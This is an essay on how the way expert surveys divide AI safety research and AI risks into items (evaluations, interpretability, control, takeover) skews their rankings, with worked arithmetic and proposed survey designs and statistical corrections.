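The comparison for data poisoning is less reassuring. Defending against it, listed under robustness, ranked 36th, while detecting poisoned data or altered models, listed under cybersecurity, ranked 52nd. Experts considered detection slightly more important but much harder to advance with $10 million. Their ratings could reflect a real difference between the two tasks or just a difference between the two groups of four people who rated them.

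The survey lists AI control as a single item under robustness, whereas *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes control one of its four main parts. AI control ranked 15th, the highest in its category. O'Brien and colleagues note that it overlaps with the oversight and monitoring of AI agents, which ranked 4th. Pooling the ratings of the two items would give a score of about 18.9 and fifth place. Control would therefore look like a leading priority, rather than just a strong one, if monitoring agents counted as part of it.

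### Several topics in one item

Many items combine topics that an expert might value differently. The third-ranked item covers evaluations of deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion. Scheming means a model secretly pursues its own aims, and situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. An expert might think tests for scheming are urgent but tests of persuasion are not. A company that builds only persuasion tests could still cite the item's high score in a grant application.

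The first-ranked item has the same problem. It covers predicting which new abilities will emerge, finding out whether scale alone can produce certain abilities, and developing methods for discovering how performance on particular tasks improves with scale. The promise score can't show which of these topics the raters had in mind. One respondent warned that research in this area could also speed up the development of dangerous abilities.

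Splitting the joined items would only partly solve the problem, because the longer list would spread the same few experts over even more questions. The survey already had twice as many items as respondents. An easier improvement would be to ask experts who rate a joined item which part they mainly had in mind.

### A title that changed

Respondents saw the name "AI Assurance and Reliability Research Priorities Survey" on the welcome page. The results came out in May 2025 as *AI Reliability & Security Research Priorities*, and the conference version uses the term "AI Safety & Security" for the same subject.

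"Assurance" means gathering evidence that a system is fit for use, which includes testing it, while "security" suggests protection against attackers. A specialist in chip security might have been less likely to open a survey about assurance, and someone who opened it might have been thinking about testing from the start. Either effect would have helped evaluations rank higher.

The title probably had only a small influence on the ratings themselves. The welcome page also described the subject as "reliability and security", and the importance question defined severe harm the same way for every area. Hardware security did attract seven raters per item. But no one tested a different title on half of the invited experts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

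The category names pose a clearer risk of misleading readers of the results. The paper advises funders to support "scalable oversight tools" within the next two years because of their high promise. Yet the survey's scalable oversight category came 12th of the 15 ranked categories, and its highest-ranked item, in which AI models debate each other before a human judge, came 32nd. The recommendation probably refers to automated monitoring of AI agents, which came 4th but belongs to another category. A funder who looked up "scalable oversight" in the list would find research that experts rated well below average.

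### The case for so much detail

O'Brien and colleagues designed a long list because shorter ones had told funders little. Earlier overviews described the field without ranking its parts, and earlier surveys asked about AI safety as a whole or about how companies should govern it. The researchers argue that without a detailed ranking, funders may favor the best-known laboratories and fashionable approaches and overlook more valuable work.

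The interpretability results support the case for a detailed list. Checking whether interpretability methods can be trusted ranked 13th of 105, while finding the individual features and circuits inside models, perhaps the field's best-known activity, ranked 60th. A single item for interpretability would have hidden this difference. The difference is also unlikely to come from one group of raters scoring more generously than another, because seven or eight people rated each item, probably almost all the same people.

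Comparisons within a category are therefore safer than comparisons across the whole list, although they are still uncertain. The two interpretability items differ by about one point in importance, or 1.4 standard errors if the two sets of ratings are treated as separate samples. Experts also disagreed far more about features and circuits than about almost any other topic, so some rated it highly despite its low average.

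The separate ratings for importance and tractability are also useful. Controlling access to models and hardening their interfaces ranked 44th, with 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. A government with hundreds of millions of dollars might reasonably start there. The researchers list such areas in a separate table because their question about $10 million over two years puts large and slow projects at a disadvantage.

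The list's length, however, makes another of the paper's findings less informative. The paper reports that 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one sub-area a 4 or higher on both questions, and calls this a strong signal of broad optimism. But each respondent rated about ten sub-areas. If each sub-area had only a 30% chance of scoring that high, independently of the others, about 97% of respondents would still give at least one sub-area those scores. The result is compatible with experts being unimpressed by most of the work in their field.

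O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional and one piece of evidence among many. They acknowledge the small sample, the uneven coverage and their subjective choices about what to include. They also suspect that the many machine learning academics who responded skewed the answers toward topics popular in that field and left views on privacy and fairness underrepresented.

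The list was incomplete. Respondents could name missing sub-areas at the end of each category, and they suggested 16 research directions that the list did not contain. None of the 16 has a score, so it is unknown whether any would have ranked in the top ten. New topics also arose as the survey ended, such as the safety of models that reason at length before they answer. The researchers hope to run a version that they can update continuously, and they consider it important that respondents can add areas to it.

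## Lists in other expert surveys on AI risks and priorities

Other surveys of AI experts have used shorter lists than the 105 sub-areas in O'Brien and colleagues' survey. A shorter list can allow many more experts to rate each item, but its items are broader, so the results depend more on where the boundaries between them fall.

### Twenty-four risks from 74 frameworks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study led by Alexander Saeri, 272 experts judged 24 risks. Between 34 and 163 people rated the severity of each risk, far more than rated any sub-area in the 2025 survey.

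Saeri's team took the survey's list from the AI Risk Repository at MIT, whose compilers had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Borrowing a taxonomy makes it harder for organisers to favour their own topics, but the list then reflects what earlier writers chose to discuss and how the compilers grouped the risks.

The team wanted clearly distinct risks, and chose this taxonomy partly because its compilers had designed it to avoid overlaps. But the team acknowledges that two of the five most severe risks overlap in practice. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to cause harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities, such as deception and weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own aims. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon could fall under either.

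These five risks have the highest mean severity, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), if organisations take no new measures against them. Catastrophic harm means, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses by 2030.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
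| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The severity scores are too close to justify ranking the five. The ranking also depends on the measure used. Experts put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at about 17%, well above the figure for false information, but misalignment is not in the top five by mean severity.

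### Merging and splitting the risks

Experts judged each risk separately, but merging or splitting risks would still change the results, because a broad risk should be at least as likely to cause a catastrophe as any of its parts.

If the organisers had merged dangerous capabilities with weapons and cyberattacks, experts answering consistently would have put the chance of catastrophe between 21.5% (if the two risks lead to the same catastrophes) and 42.5% (if they never do). The merged risk would also have taken one place in the top five instead of two.

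Splitting could have the opposite effect. The paper's best-known result is that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. One of the 18 is the weapons item, which ranges from state programmes for autonomous weapons to individuals misusing ordinary AI tools. If the organisers had divided it into three equally dangerous parts that never caused a catastrophe together, each part would have had a 7% chance, and the result would have been 17 of 26. Merging some of the six risks below 10% could have produced a combined risk above it.

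The researchers knew that their categories might hide important differences. They kept the list short because experts already had to judge severity in two scenarios, as well as the vulnerability of seven kinds of actor and 14 industries. The 18 of 24 figure is a count of categories, so it would change with different categories even if experts' fears stayed the same.

Overlap also affects the question that asked experts for up to three top concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, disinformation and influence came third with 22.1%, and the loss of consensus reality tied for fourth with 21.6%. The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defines the loss of consensus reality as personalised misinformation that leaves people without a shared view of the facts. Disinformation campaigns could contribute to that.

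Merging the two information risks would give a total between 22.1% and 43.7%, depending on how many experts chose both. A fair comparison would also merge weapons with dangerous capabilities, for a total between 26.8% and 48.4%. The merged information risk could easily overtake weapons alone, but the published percentages don't show which merged risk would rank higher.

### From 24 risks to seven domains

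MIT's *Severity Rankings*, an interactive chart, can also show averages for seven domains instead of the 24 individual risks. These averages can hide a domain's worst risk. For example, dangerous capabilities are averaged with the five other risks in their domain, including lack of transparency.

For catastrophes, the average is also the wrong way to combine risks. A domain's chance can't be lower than that of its worst risk, so the five most severe risks set these minimum figures:

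| Parent domain | Risks on the list | Among the five most severe | Minimum chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | Power centralisation, competitive dynamics | 18.0% |
| Misinformation | 2 | False information | 12.8% |
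| The other three domains | 7 | None | |

The true order of the domains could differ from the order of these minimums. Socioeconomic harm has six risks that could each cause a separate catastrophe, so its total could be far above 18%.

The table shows little sign that domains did well just because they had more entries. The two largest domains contain half of the 24 risks and have three of the top five places, where two or three would be expected by chance.

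### The harm scale is a list too

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Because the total was fixed, partition dependence could have biased their answers toward an equal share of 20 points per level.

Suppose an expert believes the chance is 5% but leans toward equal shares with a weight of 0.3, the value used in earlier examples. She would report

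0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%.

If the organisers had split the catastrophic level into two, those two levels together would have had a third of the equal shares. Her reported total would then have been 13.5%, above the 10% mark.

This bias would inflate the smaller probabilities most, which could help explain why no risk fell below 5%, even in a scenario with sensible precautions. The researchers suggest that estimates may also be high because people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their colleagues, and because subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Nobody knows how strongly these experts leaned toward equal shares. Since every risk had the same five levels, the bias probably distorted the probabilities more than the ranking.

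Each level also came with examples of ten kinds of harm, such as deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy. If a risk could cause several kinds, experts had to use the highest level that any of them reached, as MIT FutureTech explains beside its chart of the answers. Because only the worst harm counts, a consistent expert's score should not rise when the scale lists similar harms separately, as it does with property damage and financial loss, but it can fall when the scale leaves out a kind of harm.

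Experts were asked to rate AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could suffer or deserve rights, although none of the ten kinds of harm applied to AI systems. The researchers told them to adapt the examples about human rights, which many found difficult. The researchers left AI welfare out of the main figures and warn that its low ratings do not show that experts consider it unimportant. The paper's headline counts still include it as one of the 24 risks.

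### Where AI safety leaders would put more resources

In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival, answered a survey. The organisers asked whether people working on these threats should direct more or fewer resources to each of several categories, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Fifty-nine attendees agreed to share their answers publicly.

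Work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or group uses AI to seize lasting power, had the strongest support. It averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for it. "Better futures" work, which aims to make the long-term future much better than mere survival, averaged +0.51. Work on misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for themselves, averaged −0.14.

Although these ratings had no fixed total, some respondents may have imagined a fixed budget, because the question asked about changes to current spending. If so, a bias toward even division, like the one in the budget experiments, would lead them to shift resources from well-funded categories to smaller ones. For example, suppose misaligned AI takeover received 60% of the money and four other categories received 10% each. Someone drawn toward five equal shares would answer "less" for the first category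 and "more" for the other four.

The actual results lean in that direction, assuming that misaligned AI is the best-funded category. Respondents could also have had good reasons to favour neglected work, and at least one said neglectedness was the main basis for their answers. People who expected AI to be able to do most jobs by 2032 leaned toward more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected this later leaned toward less. The list cannot explain that difference, because both groups saw the same categories.

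Because takeover was divided into two categories, respondents could show that they wanted to shift the balance between them. If they had rated AI takeover as a whole at the average of its two parts, it would have scored +0.32, and this preference would have been hidden. However, one respondent regarded digital sentience, another category, as part of better futures. Another respondent wanted a separate category for slowing or pausing AI development, and would have rated it "much more".

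For a second question, respondents chose up to three of 14 sub-fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. The leading choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15% of the 58 people who answered.

The list had at least four options for work with institutions and one for technical safety research. Someone who cared mainly about institutions could use all three choices on them, while a supporter of technical research as a whole could use only one. If respondents had picked at random, those four institutional options would have received 29% of all choices and technical research 7%. If technical research had also been split into four options, random picks would have given each group 24%.

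Partition dependence would therefore have lowered technical research's share of all choices, compared with a more even list, but it does not explain why its single item ranked so low. If everyone had picked three sub-fields at random, about 21% of respondents would have chosen each one, so a pull toward equal shares should have raised technical research's figure of 15%. The low rank more likely reflects a belief that technical research already has a large share of resources or is harder to expand.

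The summit's organisers had also recommended that attendees read essays, some of which stressed AI-enabled human takeover. Some people answered after reading them, so the essays as well as the categories may have influenced the results.

### Two rankings of the same security projects

The AI security agenda by Gekker and colleagues, who come from RAND, the security company Irregular and other organisations, ranks the same list in two ways. These are the top five areas on each ranking:

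| Rank | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | Online hub of AI security resources |
| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Specifications for simulated attacks on AI systems |
| 3 | Rules for what AI agents may access | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Hardware that protects AI models and data while in use | Risk management framework for AI agents |
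| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Study of how AI could attack its own host systems |

Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) has 18 priorities because only two areas appear in both its top ten for importance and its top ten for cost-effectiveness. It describes the most cost-effective areas as foundations that the field lacks, such as shared resources. The most important areas tend to need government action or deep technical research, and many are among the hardest to carry out.

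An item's breadth affects its importance and cost-effectiveness rankings differently. A broad project can score highly for importance because it would achieve a lot, but the cost-effectiveness formula divides importance by effort and by the number of existing efforts plus one. Splitting a project can therefore give one part a much higher cost-effectiveness score.

A project with an importance of 40, an effort of 4 and three existing efforts scores 40 ÷ (4 × 4), or 2.5. If organisers split it into two halves, each with an importance of 20 and an effort of 2, and all three existing efforts concern the first half, the first half still scores 2.5 but the second scores 20 ÷ (2 × 1), or 10. The higher score may reflect a real gap, since nobody is working on the second half. But organisers could make almost any project look neglected by describing it narrowly enough, and the formula does not correct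 for that.

The people who consolidated the list also had commercial interests in some of the results. Irregular sells simulated attacks and security audits to AI companies and governments, and its staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. Specifications for simulated attacks ranked second for cost-effectiveness. The team disclosed the conflict, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether the method could favour the companies involved. Outside experts supplied the scores, which limits the organisers' influence on the ranking, but the organisers had consolidated the list that the experts scored.

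### Fifty statements about AI companies

An earlier survey used a format that produced hardly any ranking. In 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. On average, the experts agreed with every statement. All but one of the experts (98%) supported five practices: risk assessments before release, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, outside audits, simulated attacks, and limits on how people may use a model.

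The experts rated each practice separately, so they never had to say which should come first. Four of the five leading practices involve testing or assessing AI systems. If the survey had merged those four into one, testing would have been just as popular but would have held one of the top places instead of four.

### Agreement between surveys

Evaluations have done well in three surveys. They took six of the top ten places in the 2025 survey of research areas and four of the top five in 2023, and the security agenda includes simulated attacks, audits and the study of attacks by AI systems. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the lists had differed more, because all three had several entries on testing, which gave it several chances to place highly.

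Concentration of power is a better comparison because the lists treated it differently. It was the fourth most severe risk and the second most common concern in the Delphi study, but it was one of the areas that received no rank in the 2025 survey. AI-enabled human takeover, a narrower idea, had the strongest support at the 2026 summit. The two positive results suggest that the concern does not depend on one list, although some of the same essays and arguments may have influenced both groups.

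Comparing these surveys cannot show how much the lists affected the results, because the surveys also differed in their questions, response formats and participants. The Delphi experts judged how much harm each risk could cause, while the summit's attendees judged whether current spending should change. No survey split its sample between different versions of its list.

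## How to measure and reduce the effect of the list

Organisers can reduce the list's influence when they draw it up, while experts are answering, and when they analyse the results. Nobody seems to have tested these remedies on AI safety researchers, so the case for most of them rests on arithmetic or on experiments in other fields.

### Drawing up the list

Before showing experts a list, organisers can ask them an open question, such as which three lines of work they would fund next, so that the list can't influence their answers. Asking for comments on a draft is different because those experts have already seen a list. O'Brien and colleagues showed their draft to about 15 specialists, and respondents to the final survey still suggested 16 missing directions.

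Someone still has to sort the answers into groups. If two people do this separately, organisers can at least see which groupings both chose and which depended on who did the sorting.

Organisers can also adopt a written rule about how broad an item may be, for example that each should cover roughly the same number of recent papers or active researchers. This stops them from unknowingly dividing their own specialty more finely than others. But it can also bias responses toward areas that are already large. Suppose a field has 600 recent papers on evaluations, 300 on interpretability and 100 on multi-agent safety. At 100 papers per item, the areas get six items, three and one. An expert who splits a budget equally among the items then gives the areas 60%, 30% and 10%, the same as their shares of existing papers. Experts who lean toward equal splits will therefore tend to favour the status quo,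 which is a problem for a survey meant to find neglected work.

A rule based on cost avoids this. Each item could be a programme that about $10 million would fund for two years, the sum used in O'Brien and colleagues' tractability question. Estimating those costs takes more judgment than counting papers, and large security projects might not fit within that budget.

A third option is to have people with different outlooks draft rival lists. One list might divide the field by threat, another by research method and a third by stage of development. Each drafter could then mark places where a rival's list seems to split or merge areas unfairly. This takes several people's time, and it works poorly if all the drafters come from the same few organisations.

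### Different lists for different experts

Organisers with two competing lists can run the survey as a split-sample experiment, showing each list to a random half of the experts. The mean ratings are then less precise, because fewer experts see each list. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the mean is 0.13 with 60 experts and 0.18 with 30. The loss of precision is smaller for items worded identically on both lists, because organisers can pool those ratings if the two halves agree.

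Researchers who use only one list can still ask experts about each category as well as its sub-areas. This adds only one or two questions per category and gives funders who plan broad programmes ratings at the level they need. It also allows a check on importance ratings, since an expert should not rate a category below its most important part. If she does, researchers can show her both answers and invite her to change either one. Half of the experts could rate the category before they see its parts and the other half afterwards, to test whether seeing the parts changes the category's rating.

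When experts choose which categories to rate, one category may also attract more generous raters than another. To detect this, organisers could ask everyone to rate the same five familiar items. An expert who scores those five half a point above the average is probably generous elsewhere too. Some of these ratings will come from people outside the relevant specialty, so organisers might use them only to compare raters and leave them out of the ranking.

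Write-in answers are easy to collect but hard to rank. A survey with two waves can help by adding the first wave's suggestions to the second wave's list. In the 2025 survey, the experts invited late could have rated some of the 16 missing directions, though these would still have had fewer ratings than the original items. Many suggestions would also be variations on existing items, so someone would have to decide mid-survey which ones to merge.

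### Paired and best-worst comparisons

Experts can compare items instead of rating them. In a paired comparison, an expert sees two research areas and picks the more important. In a best-worst question, she sees four or five and picks the most and least important. One best-worst question with five items settles seven of the ten possible pairs, because the best item ranks above the other four and the worst also ranks below the three in the middle. This saving matters for long lists, since a list of 105 items has 5,460 pairs.

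Asking experts to compare areas removes differences in how generously they rate, since nobody can call everything important. For the same reason, comparisons can't show whether experts think all the areas are worth funding or none of them. They also require experts to know something about areas outside their own.

Near-duplicate items distort both methods. If every pair appears equally often, ranking items by the share of comparisons they win gives the same order as the Borda count, and adding a near-duplicate can change how the other items rank. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 experts preferred A to B, and the organisers then added B2, which everyone ranked just below B. B now ranks above A because it wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins 60%.

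In best-worst questions, near-duplicates take votes from each other. Suppose an expert puts evaluations first and interpretability second on a list of seven areas, and answers a question about every possible set of four. She picks evaluations as best every time they appear, and interpretability half of the times it appears. The organisers then split evaluations into two items, which she values equally and above everything else. The two meet in 15 of the 35 sets that contain either given one, and only one of them can be best. The results change although her opinion doesn't:

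| Item | Picked as best, seven items | Picked as best, eight items |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations, or each of its two parts | 100% | 79% |
| Interpretability | 50% | 29% |

Organisers can prevent this by choosing four areas for each question and then showing one item from each. The two kinds of evaluation then never appear in the same question, interpretability is compared with evaluations no more often than before, and the percentages return to 100 and 50. A separate set of questions can compare the items within each area. However, this design depends on how the organisers define the areas. If they had treated cyber evaluations and tests for deception as two areas from the start, the same problem would occur.

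### Reporting ranks with intervals

A published rank is less exact than it looks. In the 2025 survey, 16 raters scored the sixth-ranked sub-area, on hidden abilities. O'Brien and colleagues report variances of 0.38 for its importance ratings and 0.20 for its tractability ratings. If the two means are treated as independent, its promise score of 18.59 has a 95% interval from about 17.0 to 20.2. If every other score stayed the same, the sub-area could rank anywhere from about 3rd to 16th.

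Analysts usually calculate such intervals for a whole list by drawing many random samples of respondents, with replacement, and ranking the items again each time. They should sample respondents rather than individual ratings, because one person's ratings tend to be high or low together. The method fails for items with very few ratings. All three people who rated the importance of the top-ranked sub-area gave it a 5, so every new sample will also contain only 5s for it, and its importance rating will appear perfectly certain despite resting on some of the weakest evidence.

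Reporting results for categories as well as sub-areas takes almost no extra work, and it lets funders see whether a category did well as a whole or ranks where it does because of one sub-area.

### Pulling thin ratings toward the category mean

A multilevel model handles small samples better. It treats each item as a member of a category and moves its mean rating toward the category's mean, further when the item has few raters:

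adjusted mean = category mean + k × (item mean − category mean),

k = t² ÷ (t² + s² ÷ n).

Here n is the number of raters, s is the standard deviation of different experts' ratings of the same item, and t is the standard deviation of the items' true values within a category. An analyst would normally estimate s and t from the data. If s is 1 and t is 0.5, an item with three raters keeps 43% of its distance from the category mean, and an item with 16 raters keeps 80%.

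The table applies this to four sub-areas from the 2025 survey. It adjusts importance and tractability separately, using the plain average of the ranked items in each category, and then multiplies the adjusted values.

| Sub-area | Published promise score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge with scale | 21.25 | 18.1 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations | 20.22 | 20.0 |
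| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 20.19 | 20.0 |
| Detecting unmeasured or latent capabilities | 18.59 | 18.2 |

The top-ranked sub-area loses three points and falls just behind the one on hidden abilities. It drops partly because it is in the same category as research on the limits of transformers (the type of network behind most language models), which had an average importance rating of 2.33.

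The two domain-specific evaluations hardly move, because the other items in their category scored just as highly. But the same three or four people probably rated all of those items, and if they were generous, pulling an item toward its category mean can't correct for it. A fuller model would also pull each category toward the overall average and estimate each rater's generosity. Estimating generosity is possible only if raters in different categories rate some of the same items, which is the main reason to include a few items that everyone rates.

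The adjustment also gives the list a new way to affect the ranking, because the adjusted scores depend on where the organisers drew the category boundaries. Predicting new abilities is a kind of forecasting, and the organisers could have put it with the science of evaluation. If they had, the same ratings would have given it an adjusted score of 19.0 and hidden abilities a score of 18.3, reversing their order again. Analysts who use such a model should try more than one set of categories.

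Organisers also need to publish individual ratings if they want others to run these checks. With only three raters per item, colleagues might recognise a respondent from the pattern of answers, so some organisers may have to share the data privately.

### Correcting answers with a formula

A more direct remedy, suggested by the linear model from the probability experiments, is to estimate an expert's bias toward equal shares and subtract it from their answers. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* proposes such a method.

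Suppose an expert answers three separate yes-or-no questions about the source of the next major advance in AI safety. She gives a 30% chance to cyber evaluations, 25% to tests for deception, and 45% to one or the other. The two parts add up to 55%, which is 10 points too many. The equal share for a yes-or-no question is 50%, so the model becomes

answer = (1 − w) × belief + w × 50%.

Adding the answers for the two parts counts the last term twice, while the answer for the whole contains it once. The extra 10 points must therefore be w × 50%, which makes w equal to 0.2. Reversing the formula gives

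belief = (answer − 10%) ÷ 0.8,

so her beliefs are 25% for cyber evaluations, 18.75% for tests for deception and 43.75% for the two together. The parts now add up to the whole.

This works because of a property called *interior additivity*. The differences between her answers add up even though the answers themselves don't, because subtracting one answer from another cancels the equal share. Including cyber evaluations raises her answer by 20 points, from 25% to 45%, and including tests for deception raises it by 15 points, from 30% to 45%. Those differences are in the same ratio as her corrected beliefs, so an analyst who only wants to rank the two areas doesn't need to know w. The property is called "interior" because it applies to events that are neither impossible nor certain.

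Clemen and Ulu tested the correction in an experiment and found that the corrected probabilities had little or no partition dependence left, though they describe the evidence as preliminary. The method needs three answers instead of the usual one or two, and it is sensitive to small errors. If the expert had rounded her answer for the whole up to 50%, the estimate of w would have halved.

Jacobi and Hobbs's correction compares each person's hierarchical and nonhierarchical importance weights. Because the two methods have different equal shares, the shift between a person's answers shows how strongly that person is drawn toward them. For example, an expert might give evaluations 43% when weighing them as a whole against interpretability, but 50.5% in total when they make up three of four items. The equal share rose by 25 points and her answer by 7.5, so in the linear model w is 0.3 and her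 underlying weight is 40%. Jacobi and Hobbs fit their own model to many weights at once. They then examine how the utility's expansion plans rank under the original and corrected weights, and how much value is lost by using the original ones.

With two sets of answers from each person, analysts can correct each person's answers individually, which avoids the problem that Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen raised about averages. But a person's first set of answers may influence the second. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* addresses this by including two earlier answers in the model as additional predictors of each new answer.

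A correction estimated from one list may not suit another. Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, models a reported probability as the underlying belief raised to a power λ, then rescaled so that the probabilities total 100%. A λ of 1 means an accurate report, 0 means every option gets an equal share, and anything above 1 means answers are more extreme than beliefs. He fitted the model to data from 308 Berkeley students who had estimated how many heads would come up in ten tosses of a fair coin. The researchers who ran the experiment grouped the possible results in several ways.

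| How the question grouped the results | Best-fitting λ |
|---|---|
| Eleven categories, one for each number of heads | 0.82 |
| Five categories: 0–3, 4, 5, 6, 7–10 | 2.17 |
| Three categories: 0–4, 5, 6–10 | 0.05 |
| Separate questions about each number of heads | 0.70 |

These figures assume that the students believed the true probabilities. When Suleymanov instead inferred their beliefs from the separate questions, λ still ranged from 0.09 for three categories to 1.39 for five. With a single λ of 0.69 for all the lists, the model fitted the five-category answers worse than the unadjusted true probabilities did. An analyst who measured the bias on one list and used it to correct answers from another could therefore make those answers less accurate.

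All of these corrections require a known equal share for each option, so they can be applied to probabilities, weights or budgets, but not to separate ratings from 1 to 5, the format of the 2025 survey. Asking experts for a range of probabilities doesn't remove the effect of the list either, as *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found.

### Letting experts use their own divisions

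Organisers could also let experts divide the field in their usual way and combine the answers later. Bordley (2009) points out in *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently* that forcing experts to share one partition could make their probabilities less informative. His method updates a decision maker's beliefs using assessments from experts who each use a different partition. It draws on statistical work on incomplete data, where an observation may identify only a group of categories.

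In a simplified example, one expert gives evaluations as a whole a 40% chance of producing the next major advance. Another gives 25% to cyber evaluations and 10% to tests for deception, which together make up evaluations. Averaging the two experts' totals, 40% and 35%, gives 37.5% for evaluations. Only the second expert estimated the two parts separately, so dividing the 37.5% in that expert's ratio of 25 to 10 gives about 27% for cyber evaluations and 11% for tests for deception.

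*Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* presents a related method that lets people assess only the events they feel comfortable judging and accepts answers that contradict each other. The method was competitive with others on real forecasting data.

Neither approach removes the pull toward equal shares, because each expert still has a partition, whoever chose it. Both also require knowing exactly how the experts' partitions relate. If one expert's "control" includes monitoring and another's doesn't, no formula can combine their answers until someone identifies that difference.

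### The missing experiment

The most useful study would measure the effect on AI safety researchers directly. Organisers could randomly assign experts to one of two lists that differ only in whether evaluations appear as one item or three. On a final page, both groups would answer the same question about how important evaluations are as a whole. Any systematic difference between the groups' ratings would be an effect of the list on experts' judgment.

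The final page is necessary because ratings of a whole area and of its parts aren't directly comparable, even when experts are consistent. Organisers could also compare the two groups' ratings of interpretability and robustness, which would be worded the same for both, to find out whether splitting one area affects the ratings of others.

The number of experts required depends on the smallest difference worth detecting:

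raters per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size (its *power*). With a standard deviation of 1 on a five-point scale, the formula gives these numbers:

| Difference to detect | Raters per version |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 16 |
| 0.5 points | 63 |
| 0.25 points | About 250 |
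| 0.1 points | About 1,570 |

Detecting a half-point shift takes 126 people who all rate evaluations, more than twice the 53 respondents in the 2025 survey. At that survey's response rate of about 10%, the organisers would need to invite more than 1,200 researchers. The real shift may be smaller than half a point, since most effects in the 2025 replication of the partition priming experiments were weaker than in the original, according to Peer Community In. Even a quarter-point shift would be enough to reorder many closely ranked items.

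Showing both versions to the same experts, some weeks apart and in random order, would require far fewer people. If the experts' two ratings have a correlation of 0.5, about 32 people are enough to detect a difference of half a point. Some would drop out before the second round. Others would remember their first answers and try to be consistent, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

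A variation would use one sample to test the effect of splitting two different areas. The first version of the list would split evaluations into several items and keep interpretability as one, and the second would do the reverse. Both lists would be the same length, so the number of items couldn't explain a difference in the results. If the two areas changed places between versions, their order would depend on how the list divides them.

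A result for one area might not hold for others, especially if experts already have firm opinions about the area tested. Organisers could repeat the experiment with a less familiar area, such as multi-agent safety. Testing whether the effect is weaker among specialists would require a larger sample. With equal numbers of specialists and others, detecting a half-point difference between the two groups' effects would take about 500 people, four times as many as the basic experiment.

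### Is any list neutral?

A sceptic could object that these remedies have no neutral list to aim for, because every way of making items equal in size favours something. Items with equal numbers of papers favour established areas, and items with equal costs give more lines to expensive ones. The corrections appear to avoid this problem by recovering what experts believe independently of any list, but an expert who has never thought about a topic may have no such belief, only the answer she forms when she reads the question.

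No list is neutral, but organisers can still report which results hold when the list changes. If evaluations rank in the top quarter on lists arranged by threat, method and stage, a funder has good reason to think their rank doesn't depend on one person's categories. If interpretability comes second on one list and in the bottom half on another, organisers should report that its rank depends on how the survey divides the field. They should publish the lists before collecting answers, so that they can't later drop one whose results they dislike.

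Lists written by people with similar training may all leave out the same areas, and agreement between the lists would not show how experts value those areas.

The sceptic's argument is also weaker when the survey serves a particular decision. A funder dividing money among four grant programmes has a reason to ask experts about those four, even if they aren't natural divisions of the field. The pull toward equal shares would still affect the answers, so the funder should test the result against another list. But the funder wouldn't have to translate a ranking of 105 sub-areas into a choice among four programmes that no expert was asked about.
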